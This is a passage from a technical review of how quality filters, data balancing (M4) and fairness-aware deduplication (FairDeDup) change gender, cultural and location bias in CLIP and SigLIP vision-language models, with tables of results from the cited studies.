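Comparisons of released models couldn't isolate the effect of a quality filter, even for DFN, whose models had the highest association scores. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran a much better test in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. From a web collection of 100 billion pairs, they made three datasets of 5 billion pairs each: a random sample of English pairs, English pairs selected by CLIP score, and pairs selected by a classifier trained on web data to detect mismatched pairs. They then trained models of the same size on each dataset for up to 30 billion examples. The datasets are equally large, so quantity can't explain differences in the results. Language can't explain the difference between the first two either, but the classifier's selection may include other languages, which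 could account for some of its results.

| Error on each test after 30 billion examples | Random English pairs | CLIP-score filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 6.2% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Landmarks (GLDv2) | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Guessing the country (Dollar Street) | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
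| Guessing the country (GeoDE) | 68.9% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Guessing the region (GeoDE) | 55.8% | 63.7% | 71.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that quality filters reduce cultural diversity. Averaged over the six tests below ImageNet in the table, error rose from 49.5% to 55.0% with the CLIP-score filter and to 61.8% with the classifier. Most of the CLIP-score filter's increase comes from guessing locations, where error rose by 9 points on average, compared with about 2 on the three recognition tests. The classifier's average combines a slight improvement in recognising household objects with a much larger decline in recognising landmarks. Perhaps the classifier rejected captions that consist mostly of a place name, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

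As training went on, CLIP-score filtering helped less on standard tests, such as ImageNet and COCO, and did more harm on the cultural tests. After 1 billion examples, it had lowered the average error on the standard tests by 3.4 points and raised the average error on the cultural tests by 0.8. After 30 billion, the reduction was 1.1 points and the increase 5.5. A developer who chose the filter based on short runs and standard tests would therefore overestimate its benefit and hardly notice its harm.

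With the CLIP-score filter, error on Dollar Street images rose by 0.8 points for households in the lowest income group and 3.4 points for those in the highest. The gap between the two groups narrowed, but only because the model lost more accuracy on the belongings of richer households.

The two quality filters had opposite effects on gender bias. Wang and colleagues measured model representation bias by having each model choose between "male" and "female" for random ImageNet images. The model trained on random English pairs chose "male" for 81% of the images, compared with 64% for the model trained with the CLIP-score filter and 86% for the one trained with the classifier. Each dataset had only one model, and the models' scores varied considerably during training, but their order was the same at all five points where the researchers measured them.

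This seems to conflict with the finding that CLIP-score filtering increased men's share of the faces in CommonPool, but the two studies used different pools and measured different things. ImageNet images often contain no people, so whether a model matches them to "male" or "female" depends on what else appears with those words in its training data. A filter could discard more images of women and still remove some of the links between "male" and ordinary objects.

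Collecting more unfiltered data had little effect on gender bias. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of different image-text pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion, with the same amount of training, their models still chose "male" about 85% of the time and linked gender with occupations as strongly as before. The additional data did help with predicting countries. One model's accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, while results on standard tests did not change significantly. A larger dataset helps with rare subjects because it contains more examples of them, but it doesn't reduce a skew in common subjects if the new data has the same skew.

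### Words printed in images

CLIP-score filtering also selects for images that contain text. If the title on a book cover also appears in the alt-text, CLIP can match the two by reading the title, even if it recognises nothing else on the cover. The contrastive loss rewards this because a printed title often identifies the right caption in a batch more reliably than the rest of the image does.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that text-recognition software found printed text in 54.6% of nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B. In 33% of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption, which the paper calls a parrot caption. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the image exactly as written, or 30% when near matches were included to allow for software errors.

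To measure how much the text contributed to CLIP scores, the researchers painted over it, filling each area with the surrounding colours. As a control, they painted over areas of the same shapes as the text in other images.

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without printed text | 0.322 |
| With printed text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Control for removing all text | 0.326 |
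| Only words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control for removing shared words | 0.334 |

Painting over the text lowered the score much more than painting over other areas did, so damage to the picture does not fully explain the drop. Removing only the words shared with the caption had nearly the same effect as removing all the text. Without its text, the average image would score slightly below the 0.3 required for LAION-400M, though some images scored higher without it.

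The figures don't show how much of LAION's printed text is due to the filter, because Lin and colleagues examined pairs that had already passed it. Book covers, posters and advertisements are common on the web even without filtering. Running the same software on an unfiltered pool such as CommonPool would show how much the filter adds. The filter may favor images that contain text, since the websites with the highest pass rates in *Who's in and who's out?* include Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where many of the images are worksheets.

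A model trained on pairs filtered with CLIP can respond to text in images even more strongly than CLIP does. Lin and colleagues rendered words on blank backgrounds and measured how closely models matched each image to its word. A model trained on LAION-2B matched them more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP, which was used to filter that dataset. They also trained new models on LAION-2B subsets with different amounts of text in the images. Models trained on parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in the image, became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on ordinary tasks. Filtering the next dataset with such a model could increase the share of printed text again.

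This preference may also add to the language gap. CLIP learned from English captions, so the text on an English poster probably raises its score more than the text on a Thai one. Painting over the text in images and comparing how much the score drops for each language would test this.

T-MARS, a filter that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2023, hides the text in an image before CLIP scores how well the image matches its caption. This avoids discarding every image with text, which would remove useful photographs of streets, shops and packaged food. A photograph of a lorry with a company's name on the side can still pass if the caption mentions a lorry, but an image that matches its caption only through the printed words is likely to fail. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) lists T-MARS among the methods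 that have improved on ordinary CLIP-score filtering. Better results on standard tests don't show whether hiding text also changes which people and places remain in the dataset. Finding out would require an audit of pass rates like the one for CommonPool.

### Models that select their own training data

T-MARS still depends on an existing CLIP model, so its filtering is limited by whatever that model failed to learn. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's CLIP has trouble with things that became known after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. Using it as a filter could therefore remove the examples from which a new model would learn about them. *Who's in and who's out?* found slightly higher pass rates for more recent web addresses, but the age of an address is weak evidence of whether its image shows something new.

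Their alternative, Self-Filtering, has a model select data for its own training. The model first trains on the whole collection, then scores every pair by cosine similarity. The 30% with the highest scores become twice as likely as the rest to appear in the next round of training. Scoring and training repeat for eight rounds, so a pair that scores badly at first can be preferred later.

Because no pair is discarded, the effect on the balance of groups should be limited. Suppose the preferred 30% included 28.6% of images of men and 24.8% of images of women, the same gender gap as among the pairs that passed the filter in CommonPool. Doubling the weight of the preferred pairs would multiply the total weight of images of men by 1.286 and of women by 1.248. Men would then outnumber women by about 46%, up from 42%. If the filter discarded everything else, they would outnumber women by 64%.

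The researchers tested the method on 11.5 million pairs from DataComp's smallest pool, training three models for each version of the data:

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Only the 30% with the highest OpenAI CLIP scores | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| All pairs, with those 30% given extra weight | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Self-Filtering | 9.6% | 19.2% |
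| New model trained on Self-Filtering's final selection | 9.9% | 19.7% |

The improvements over using all pairs are small, and the improvement in the average is within the variation between runs. Training only on the highest-scoring pairs was the best option early in training, but it ended up worse than no filtering. Wang and colleagues found a similar fading benefit with billions of pairs.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that a model choosing its own data could drift towards a biased set of easy examples. A low score may mean the caption is wrong, or only that the model hasn't yet learned what the image shows. A model takes longer to learn about groups and places that are rare in the data, and may give accurate pairs about them low scores in the meantime. Keeping the full collection in the mixture reduces this risk, but the researchers say they have not fully solved the problem.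 Their main results are averages over standard tasks, which can't show whether Self-Filtering treats some groups or regions worse than others.

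## Training on data balanced or pruned to reduce bias

Filters for quality or safety can unintentionally change the balance of groups in a collection. Researchers have also selected training data to reduce bias. Some make groups equally common and remove correlations between groups and occupations, while others change which near-duplicate images a collection keeps. Both approaches lower several measures of bias, but rarely to zero, and some measures get worse.

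### How M4 selects pairs

For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed an algorithm called M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching), which reduces representation bias and association bias in a collection at the same time. It gives each image-text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which the researchers use as the probability of keeping the pair. As in the definitions of the two biases, $s_k$ is 1 if a pair belongs to group $k$, $y_r$ is 1 if it carries label $r$, and $\pi_k$ is the group's target share. The weights should satisfy two conditions for every group and label:

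$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

The averages cover the whole original collection, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition brings each group to its target share. If the first holds, the second makes the label equally common inside and outside the group.

In the earlier example, 40 of the 500 images of men and 10 of the 500 images of women show pilots. One solution is to keep a quarter of the male pilots, all the female pilots, all the other men and 460 of the 490 other women. This removes 60 images and leaves 470 men and 470 women, with 10 pilots in each group. Weights can't add images, however, so if a collection has no female pilots, the only exact solution is to discard every image of a pilot.

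Many sets of weights can satisfy the conditions. M4 chooses the one that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\,(q-\eta)^2\big]+V\times(\text{total violation of the conditions})$$

where $\eta$ is the share of pairs to keep, $u$ is an optional score for how valuable a pair is, and $V$ controls how heavily violations count. The first term keeps the weights close to $\eta$, so that M4 favours no pair more than it needs to. The conditions are penalties instead of strict requirements because they can conflict. On Google's WebLI collection, the researchers could keep at most 90% of the pairs and still satisfy them. M4 processes one pair at a time, and the number of pairs it needs before its settings stabilise depends on how many groups and labels there are, not on the size of the collection.

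M4 also requires labels for who and what each pair shows. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues applied a classifier to the images and searched the texts for relevant words, and they kept the two sets of labels separate. Merging them could hide a bias. Suppose the classifier detects an occupation in two of four images of men and in none of four images of women, while the texts mention it for two of the women. The merged labels would look balanced, with two out of four for each gender, but the images would still link the occupation with men.

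### What balancing did to CLIP

The researchers compared three versions of the data. The first was the original, and in the second, which they called "balanced", perceived men and women were equally common and perceived gender was unrelated to occupation. The third also removed the links between gender and 42 proxies, such as briefcases, helmets, cars and toothbrushes, that might connect gender with an occupation indirectly. A language model had suggested the list of proxies.

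The researchers trained over 150 models. Training each CLIP model on a billion English image-text pairs took about 1.3 days on 64 of Google's chips. They tried two encoder sizes and two embedding lengths, with three random seeds for each setup. To find out how quickly a model learns and unlearns a bias, they switched some runs between the original data and one of the other versions after 10% or 90% of training.

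Each model chose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 random ImageNet images, and representation bias was measured as the average difference between the two probabilities. Training on either altered version of the data brought this average closer to zero. Adding proxies helped most in models with long embeddings.

To measure association bias, they used two sets of face photographs and one set of photographs of people in everyday scenes. They averaged the absolute gap between men and women in the probability of each occupation. Balancing the data reduced this gap too, but adding proxies made the reduction smaller. Longer training on the original data increased the gap.

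#### Why proxies help one bias and hurt the other

Most ImageNet images show objects, not people. Links in the data between men and objects such as cars and tools could lead an ideal CLIP model to prefer "man" for these images, but a surplus of men alone would not. The proxies remove these links, so it makes sense that they reduce representation bias.

The proxies also add dozens of conditions to the ones on occupations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the conditions probably compete. If M4 can't satisfy them all, it may leave a slightly stronger link between gender and "nurse" while weakening the one between gender and "briefcase". They did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by running M4 with different numbers of proxies and measuring the link that remains between gender and each occupation.

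Their causal analysis suggests another reason. Balancing an incomplete list of proxies may not weaken the association between gender and occupation, and can even strengthen it. Suppose cockpits associate pilots with men and airline uniforms associate them with women, so that the two roughly cancel out. Balancing uniforms but not cockpits would remove only the association with women, leaving a stronger overall association with men.

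#### Why timing matters for representation bias

A model's representation bias depended heavily on the last data it saw, even if that was only 10% of its training. Training on the original data and then briefly on balanced data therefore reduced this bias effectively, while switching from balanced data to the original data undid the benefit. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training done on balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

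The study doesn't explain this difference, but a possible reason is how the two biases are measured. Representation bias is a signed average over all the images, and every image is compared with the same two prompts, "man" and "woman". Suppose a model rates "man" above "woman" by 0.03 for a lorry and 0.02 for a drill, rates them equally for a teapot, and rates "woman" higher by 0.01 for a handbag. The average lead for "man" is 0.01. If a little more training lowers the similarity of "man" to every image by 0.01, the average becomes zero, although the model still distinguishes between lorries and handbags as much as before.

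Association bias is an average of absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and no single shift can remove them all. Each occupation also has its own text embedding, which changes mainly when that word appears. If an occupation occurs in one of every 100,000 pairs, training includes about 10,000 examples of it, with only about 1,000 in the last tenth, so the early examples may still affect the final model. By contrast, about 12% of pairs involve men and 12% involve women, so every batch contains about 2,000 examples of each.

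If this explanation is right, a short period of balanced training would correct the average bias but leave many object associations in place. Researchers could check this by reporting the bias separately for lorries, handbags and other categories. The size of the effect may also depend on the learning-rate schedule. The published settings imply that the learning rate was still almost 30% of its maximum at the end of training, so late batches could change the models considerably. They would have less influence if the learning rate fell close to zero.

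Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start of training, because adding it at the end does too little for association bias.

### What balancing costs

Balancing improved CLIP's classification of images on average, but made it worse at matching images with captions. Both effects were statistically significant ($p<10^{-5}$). They seem to occur because balancing left fewer people in the data, reducing the number of "adult" labels by around 25%. Few ImageNet images are about people, whereas about 40% of COCO images have captions that mention them.

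To test this, the researchers randomly discarded pairs with people from the original data. Again, classification improved and matching got worse. Balancing can therefore appear harmless, or even helpful, if the models are tested only on objects. The models remained just as good at telling men from women, so any reduction in bias did not come from losing the ability to recognise gender.

The loss in matching disappeared in a later experiment with SigLIP. The researchers first removed pairs whose image and text matched poorly. They then trained one model on the remaining data and another on a version balanced with proxies, using 10 billion examples for each.

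| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |

To measure the gender gaps, the researchers showed the model one image of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 points means 65%. Even after balancing, the model's choices for the most strongly gendered occupation were far from an even split.

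The SigLIP experiment used cleaner data, a different loss function and longer training than the CLIP experiments, so it is unclear which of these changes kept matching from getting worse. It also compared only one model of each kind, and the improvements in accuracy are small enough that a second pair might not show them. The reductions in bias are larger and appear on all three sets of images.

### SigLIP 2

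In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later applied these balancing techniques to WebLI to reduce both the difference in how often men and women appear and the links between gender and occupation. They report representation bias in percentage points from an even split, so 35.5 means that a model matches random images with "men" about 85.5% of the time.

| Image encoder | Image size in pixels | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
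|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 86 million parameters | 256 | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| Large, 303 million | 256 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| Large, 303 million | 384 | 34.8 | 6.6 |
| So400m, 400 million | 384 | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| Giant, 1 billion | 384 | none | 4.9 |

These reductions are much bigger than M4's for association bias, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data selection. SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and to locate the objects they describe. In the last fifth of training, it learned to predict the features of a whole image from small or partly hidden views of it. It used a different tokenizer (the component that divides text into units), and 10% of its pairs came from non-English web pages.

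Multilingual training data is unlikely to be the main cause of SigLIP 2's lower representation bias. mSigLIP, a version of the original SigLIP trained on multilingual data, had a representation bias of 37.3, compared with 7.2 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. A larger dataset is also a poor explanation, because *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* found that adding more unfiltered pairs had little effect on gender bias. Balancing the data is therefore the most likely cause, but confirming this would require comparing two SigLIP 2 models that differ only in whether their data was balanced.

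Tschannen and colleagues note that larger models tend to have less representation bias. That pattern is weak in the original SigLIP, where all sizes score between 33 and 37. In SigLIP 2, most of the difference is between the base models and all the larger ones, and the base models also had an extra stage of training. In that stage, they trained on another 4 billion examples, using only pairs that a larger model had helped select as useful. If that selection favoured one gender, it could have undone part of the balancing, because representation bias reflects the data a model sees last.

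The evidence for this is mixed. A base model with larger patches had even stricter selection in the extra stage but a slightly lower bias of 16.6. Google DeepMind also released base models that accept images of any shape and were apparently trained without this extra stage. Measuring their bias would help, although they also differ from the standard models in other ways.

The published results also leave out association bias, although the data selection was meant to reduce it. M4 affected representation bias and association bias differently, so a fall in one doesn't guarantee a similar fall in the other. The new training also only slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street's photographs of household objects, which was 32.0 points for the large SigLIP model and 31.1 for its successor.

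### Choosing which near-duplicate to keep

Web collections contain many duplicate and near-duplicate images. Removing some of them saves computing time with little loss of accuracy, but it can change which people appear in the data. In *FairDeDup* (2024), Slyman, Lee and colleagues measured this effect and tried to correct it.

They started with SemDeDup, which uses CLIP to embed every image and sorts the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. Within a cluster, it treats images whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold as duplicates and keeps the one farthest from the cluster's centre. The clusters are necessary because checking all of LAION-400M's images against one another would take about $1.5\times10^{17}$ comparisons.

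Earlier tests had shown that SemDeDup works about as well if it keeps a random duplicate, so the researchers could choose which duplicate to keep for another purpose. They wrote descriptions of 110 groups that combined age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and embedded the descriptions with CLIP. For each cluster, FairDeDup calculates the average similarity between each description and the images kept so far. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image most similar to the description with the lowest average.

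For example, suppose the images kept so far in a cluster of doctors have an average similarity of 0.27 to "man" and 0.24 to "woman". If the next three duplicates have similarities of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.29 to "woman", FairDeDup keeps the one with 0.29. Treating each cluster separately prevents the algorithm from making up for a lack of female doctors by keeping more female nurses. It also prevents FairDeDup from correcting an imbalance between clusters. If CLIP puts male and female dancers in different clusters, one cluster has few images of women to keep and the other has few images of men.

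Slyman and colleagues trained the same CLIP architecture on all the available LAION-400M pairs and on two subsets half that size, one selected by SemDeDup and the other by FairDeDup. The model trained on all the data had the right label among its top five predictions for 89.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 89.7% for each of the other two. They then measured gaps in accuracy between groups on FACET's 52 categories of person, and how far each group's share of search results on FairFace differed from its share of the collection.

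| Measure | All pairs | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average accuracy gap | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, largest accuracy gap | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, average accuracy gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone, largest accuracy gap | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger people, average accuracy gap | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older people, average accuracy gap | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
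| Gender, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup worsened every gender measure and had mixed effects on the other measures. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on gender, skin tone and race, but worse on two of the three age measures. It mostly brought gender bias back to about the same level as with the full data. Search results were less skewed by race with FairDeDup than with the full data.

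Comparing the two halves is fairer than comparing either with the full collection. The researchers trained each model on 16 passes through its dataset, so models trained on half the pairs saw half as many examples. The largest gaps are the least reliable, because a category needed only 25 people from each group to be included. With 25 people, a model's accuracy can easily be 10 points too high or too low by chance. The researchers also seem to have trained only one model of each kind.

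In a separate test on FACET's own images, pruning changed the mix of people only slightly. Before pruning, 32.9% of the people were not labelled as masculine. SemDeDup reduced this share to 31.9% and FairDeDup to 32.3%, averaged over ten trials. FairDeDup avoided about 40% of SemDeDup's loss for gender and about 70% for skin tone. These differences were statistically significant. FairDeDup reduces the loss of less common groups but doesn't make them equally common, which fits its modest effect on the models.

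FairDeDup depends on how CLIP represents each group. If CLIP gives a woman in a hard hat a low similarity to "woman", the algorithm may keep a more stereotypical image instead. The running averages could then become more equal while the link between women and certain clothes grew stronger. The published tests didn't measure this.

### Models that reveal gender after balancing

One argument against balancing is that nobody can label everything that correlates with gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking. If children often appear in the cooking pictures but aren't labeled, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

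To measure such effects, Wang and colleagues asked how well a second network could guess a person's gender from an object recogniser's output. They called its accuracy model leakage. They also measured dataset leakage, the accuracy of guesses based on the correct labels. Since a recogniser makes mistakes, the researchers randomly changed some of those labels until they were no more accurate than the recogniser. They defined bias amplification as

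$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

where $\lambda_M(a)$ is the leakage of a model with accuracy $a$ and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the leakage of labels with the same accuracy. A guess at random would be right 50% of the time.

They then removed COCO images until each object appeared almost equally often with men and women. They did the same for actions in another dataset, imSitu.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
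|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Leakage from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Leakage from the model | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 score | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false detections, and higher is better. In the balanced versions of both datasets, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models still revealed a lot. Wang and colleagues concluded that balancing doesn't meaningfully reduce amplification.

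Amplification is the difference between model leakage and dataset leakage, though, and both fell. On COCO, model leakage fell from 20.5 points above chance to 13.2, a reduction of about a third. On imSitu it fell by only 2 points, which is stronger evidence for the paper's argument. The balanced COCO model also learned from 73% fewer images. Without a model trained on a random sample of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in leakage and accuracy came from balancing.

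The measure may exaggerate amplification because the second network calculated dataset leakage from yes-or-no labels but model leakage from the recogniser's exact scores, which can contain more information. For instance, a recogniser might be slightly less certain of a handbag when a man holds it, and the network could use this difference even if every final answer were right.

### Gender in the background

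In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined how many cues they would have to remove from an image before it contained no information about gender. They trained classifiers to predict perceived gender from altered COCO photographs. The percentages below show how often a classifier given one photograph of a man and one of a woman could tell which was which.

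| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of which of COCO's 80 objects were present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| A rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
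| The photograph's average colour | 58.0% |

Average colour contains some information about gender, probably because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while women more often appear close up. People labelled female took up 18% of the image on average, and people labelled male took up 13%. Meister and colleagues report similar results after balancing the number of men and women. Even ten objects chosen at random from the 80 were enough for a score of 58%.

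They argue that attempts to remove all such cues are largely futile, because a model also needs many of them to recognise objects and scenes. A tennis court is evidence of gender in COCO, but hiding it would make tennis harder to recognise. When they tested a method that learns to hide gender in images, 77% of the pixels it removed came from the background. If people take up less than a fifth of most images, removing pixels at random would take an even larger share from the background, so the 77% figure is less striking than it seems.

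A classifier's success also doesn't prove that other models use the same cues. Meister and colleagues trained theirs to predict gender, and its score of 58% from colour is only 8 points above chance. A model trained to recognise objects might ignore colour differences of this size. Meister and colleagues say that the cues are not necessarily harmful.

### Reducing bias without removing gender

These studies make a good case that balancing can't remove every trace of gender, but it doesn't have to aim for that. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe balancing as "impactful but insufficient". Their balanced models recognised gender as well as the unbalanced ones did, but linked it less strongly with occupations. A network that guesses gender from a model's output would probably succeed on both kinds of model, so measuring leakage could miss the improvement. For a picture search, whether a query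 for "pilot" favours men matters more than leakage.

Other methods may reduce a specific bias more than balancing the data does. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested classifiers that predict income from a standard set of census records. Balancing reduced the difference in positive predictions between men and women from 18.6 to 9.1 points. Methods that changed the training process or adjusted the predictions afterwards reduced it to about 1 point, with somewhat more errors. These were small classifiers, but the result supports the researchers' advice to combine balancing with other methods. One such method, used in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), edits a model's embeddings after training.

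Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained an object recogniser alongside a second model that predicted gender from the recogniser's internal features. They trained the recogniser to make those predictions fail. On the original COCO data, this reduced leakage from 70.5% to 64.9%, while the F1 score fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. Balancing the data instead reduced leakage slightly further but lowered accuracy much more. Combining the two methods brought leakage down to 54.9%, close to chance, but the F1 score fell to 39.0.

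#### Balancing everything in the photograph

Balancing a dataset by selecting existing images becomes harder with each attribute researchers want to balance. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have over a million combinations, most of which will lack images of at least one gender. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) addresses this by changing the people in the photographs instead.

The method uses an image generator to replace the largest person in a COCO or OpenImages photograph, and the next largest if that person is also prominent. It makes 30 versions for each group, such as 30 with a woman and 30 with a man. Since the rest of the photograph stays the same, everything else in it, such as a kitchen, children or a skateboard, appears equally often with each gender, whether or not it is labeled. The person's size and position should also stay roughly the same, which removes two of the cues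 that Meister and colleagues found.

Unlike M4, this method can add people that a collection lacks, such as female pilots. However, the generated people may reflect the generator's own stereotypes, and a model could learn to associate gender with the traces of editing. Generating the images took 72 hours on six high-end graphics processors. LAION-400M has more than 300 times as many images with people as COCO has images in total, so the method would need far more computation for a web-scale collection.

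### Measured changes and their costs

The figures below use different scales, so reductions are comparable only between rows with the same measure. For FairDeDup, the "before" figure is for data pruned with SemDeDup, not the full collection.

| Intervention | Measure | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 with proxies, SigLIP | Largest gender gap for an occupation, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | About 10% of pairs; no loss on ImageNet or COCO |
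| M4 with proxies, SigLIP | Largest gender gap for an occupation, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | As above |
| Balanced data and new training methods, large SigLIP 2 | Representation bias | 35.5 | 7.3 | Cost of balancing unknown; ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.5% |
| FairDeDup | MaxSkew for gender | 0.153 | 0.125 | COCO retrieval fell from 63.2% to 62.6% |
| FairDeDup | MaxSkew for age | 0.224 | 0.296 | As above |
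| Balancing COCO's objects by gender | Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 73% of images; F1 fell from 53.8 to 42.9 |
| Balancing imSitu's actions by gender | Model leakage | 76.9% | 74.8% | 40% of images; F1 fell from 40.1 to 33.9 |
| Training against an opponent, original COCO | Model leakage | 70.5% | 64.9% | F1 fell from 53.8 to 52.5 |
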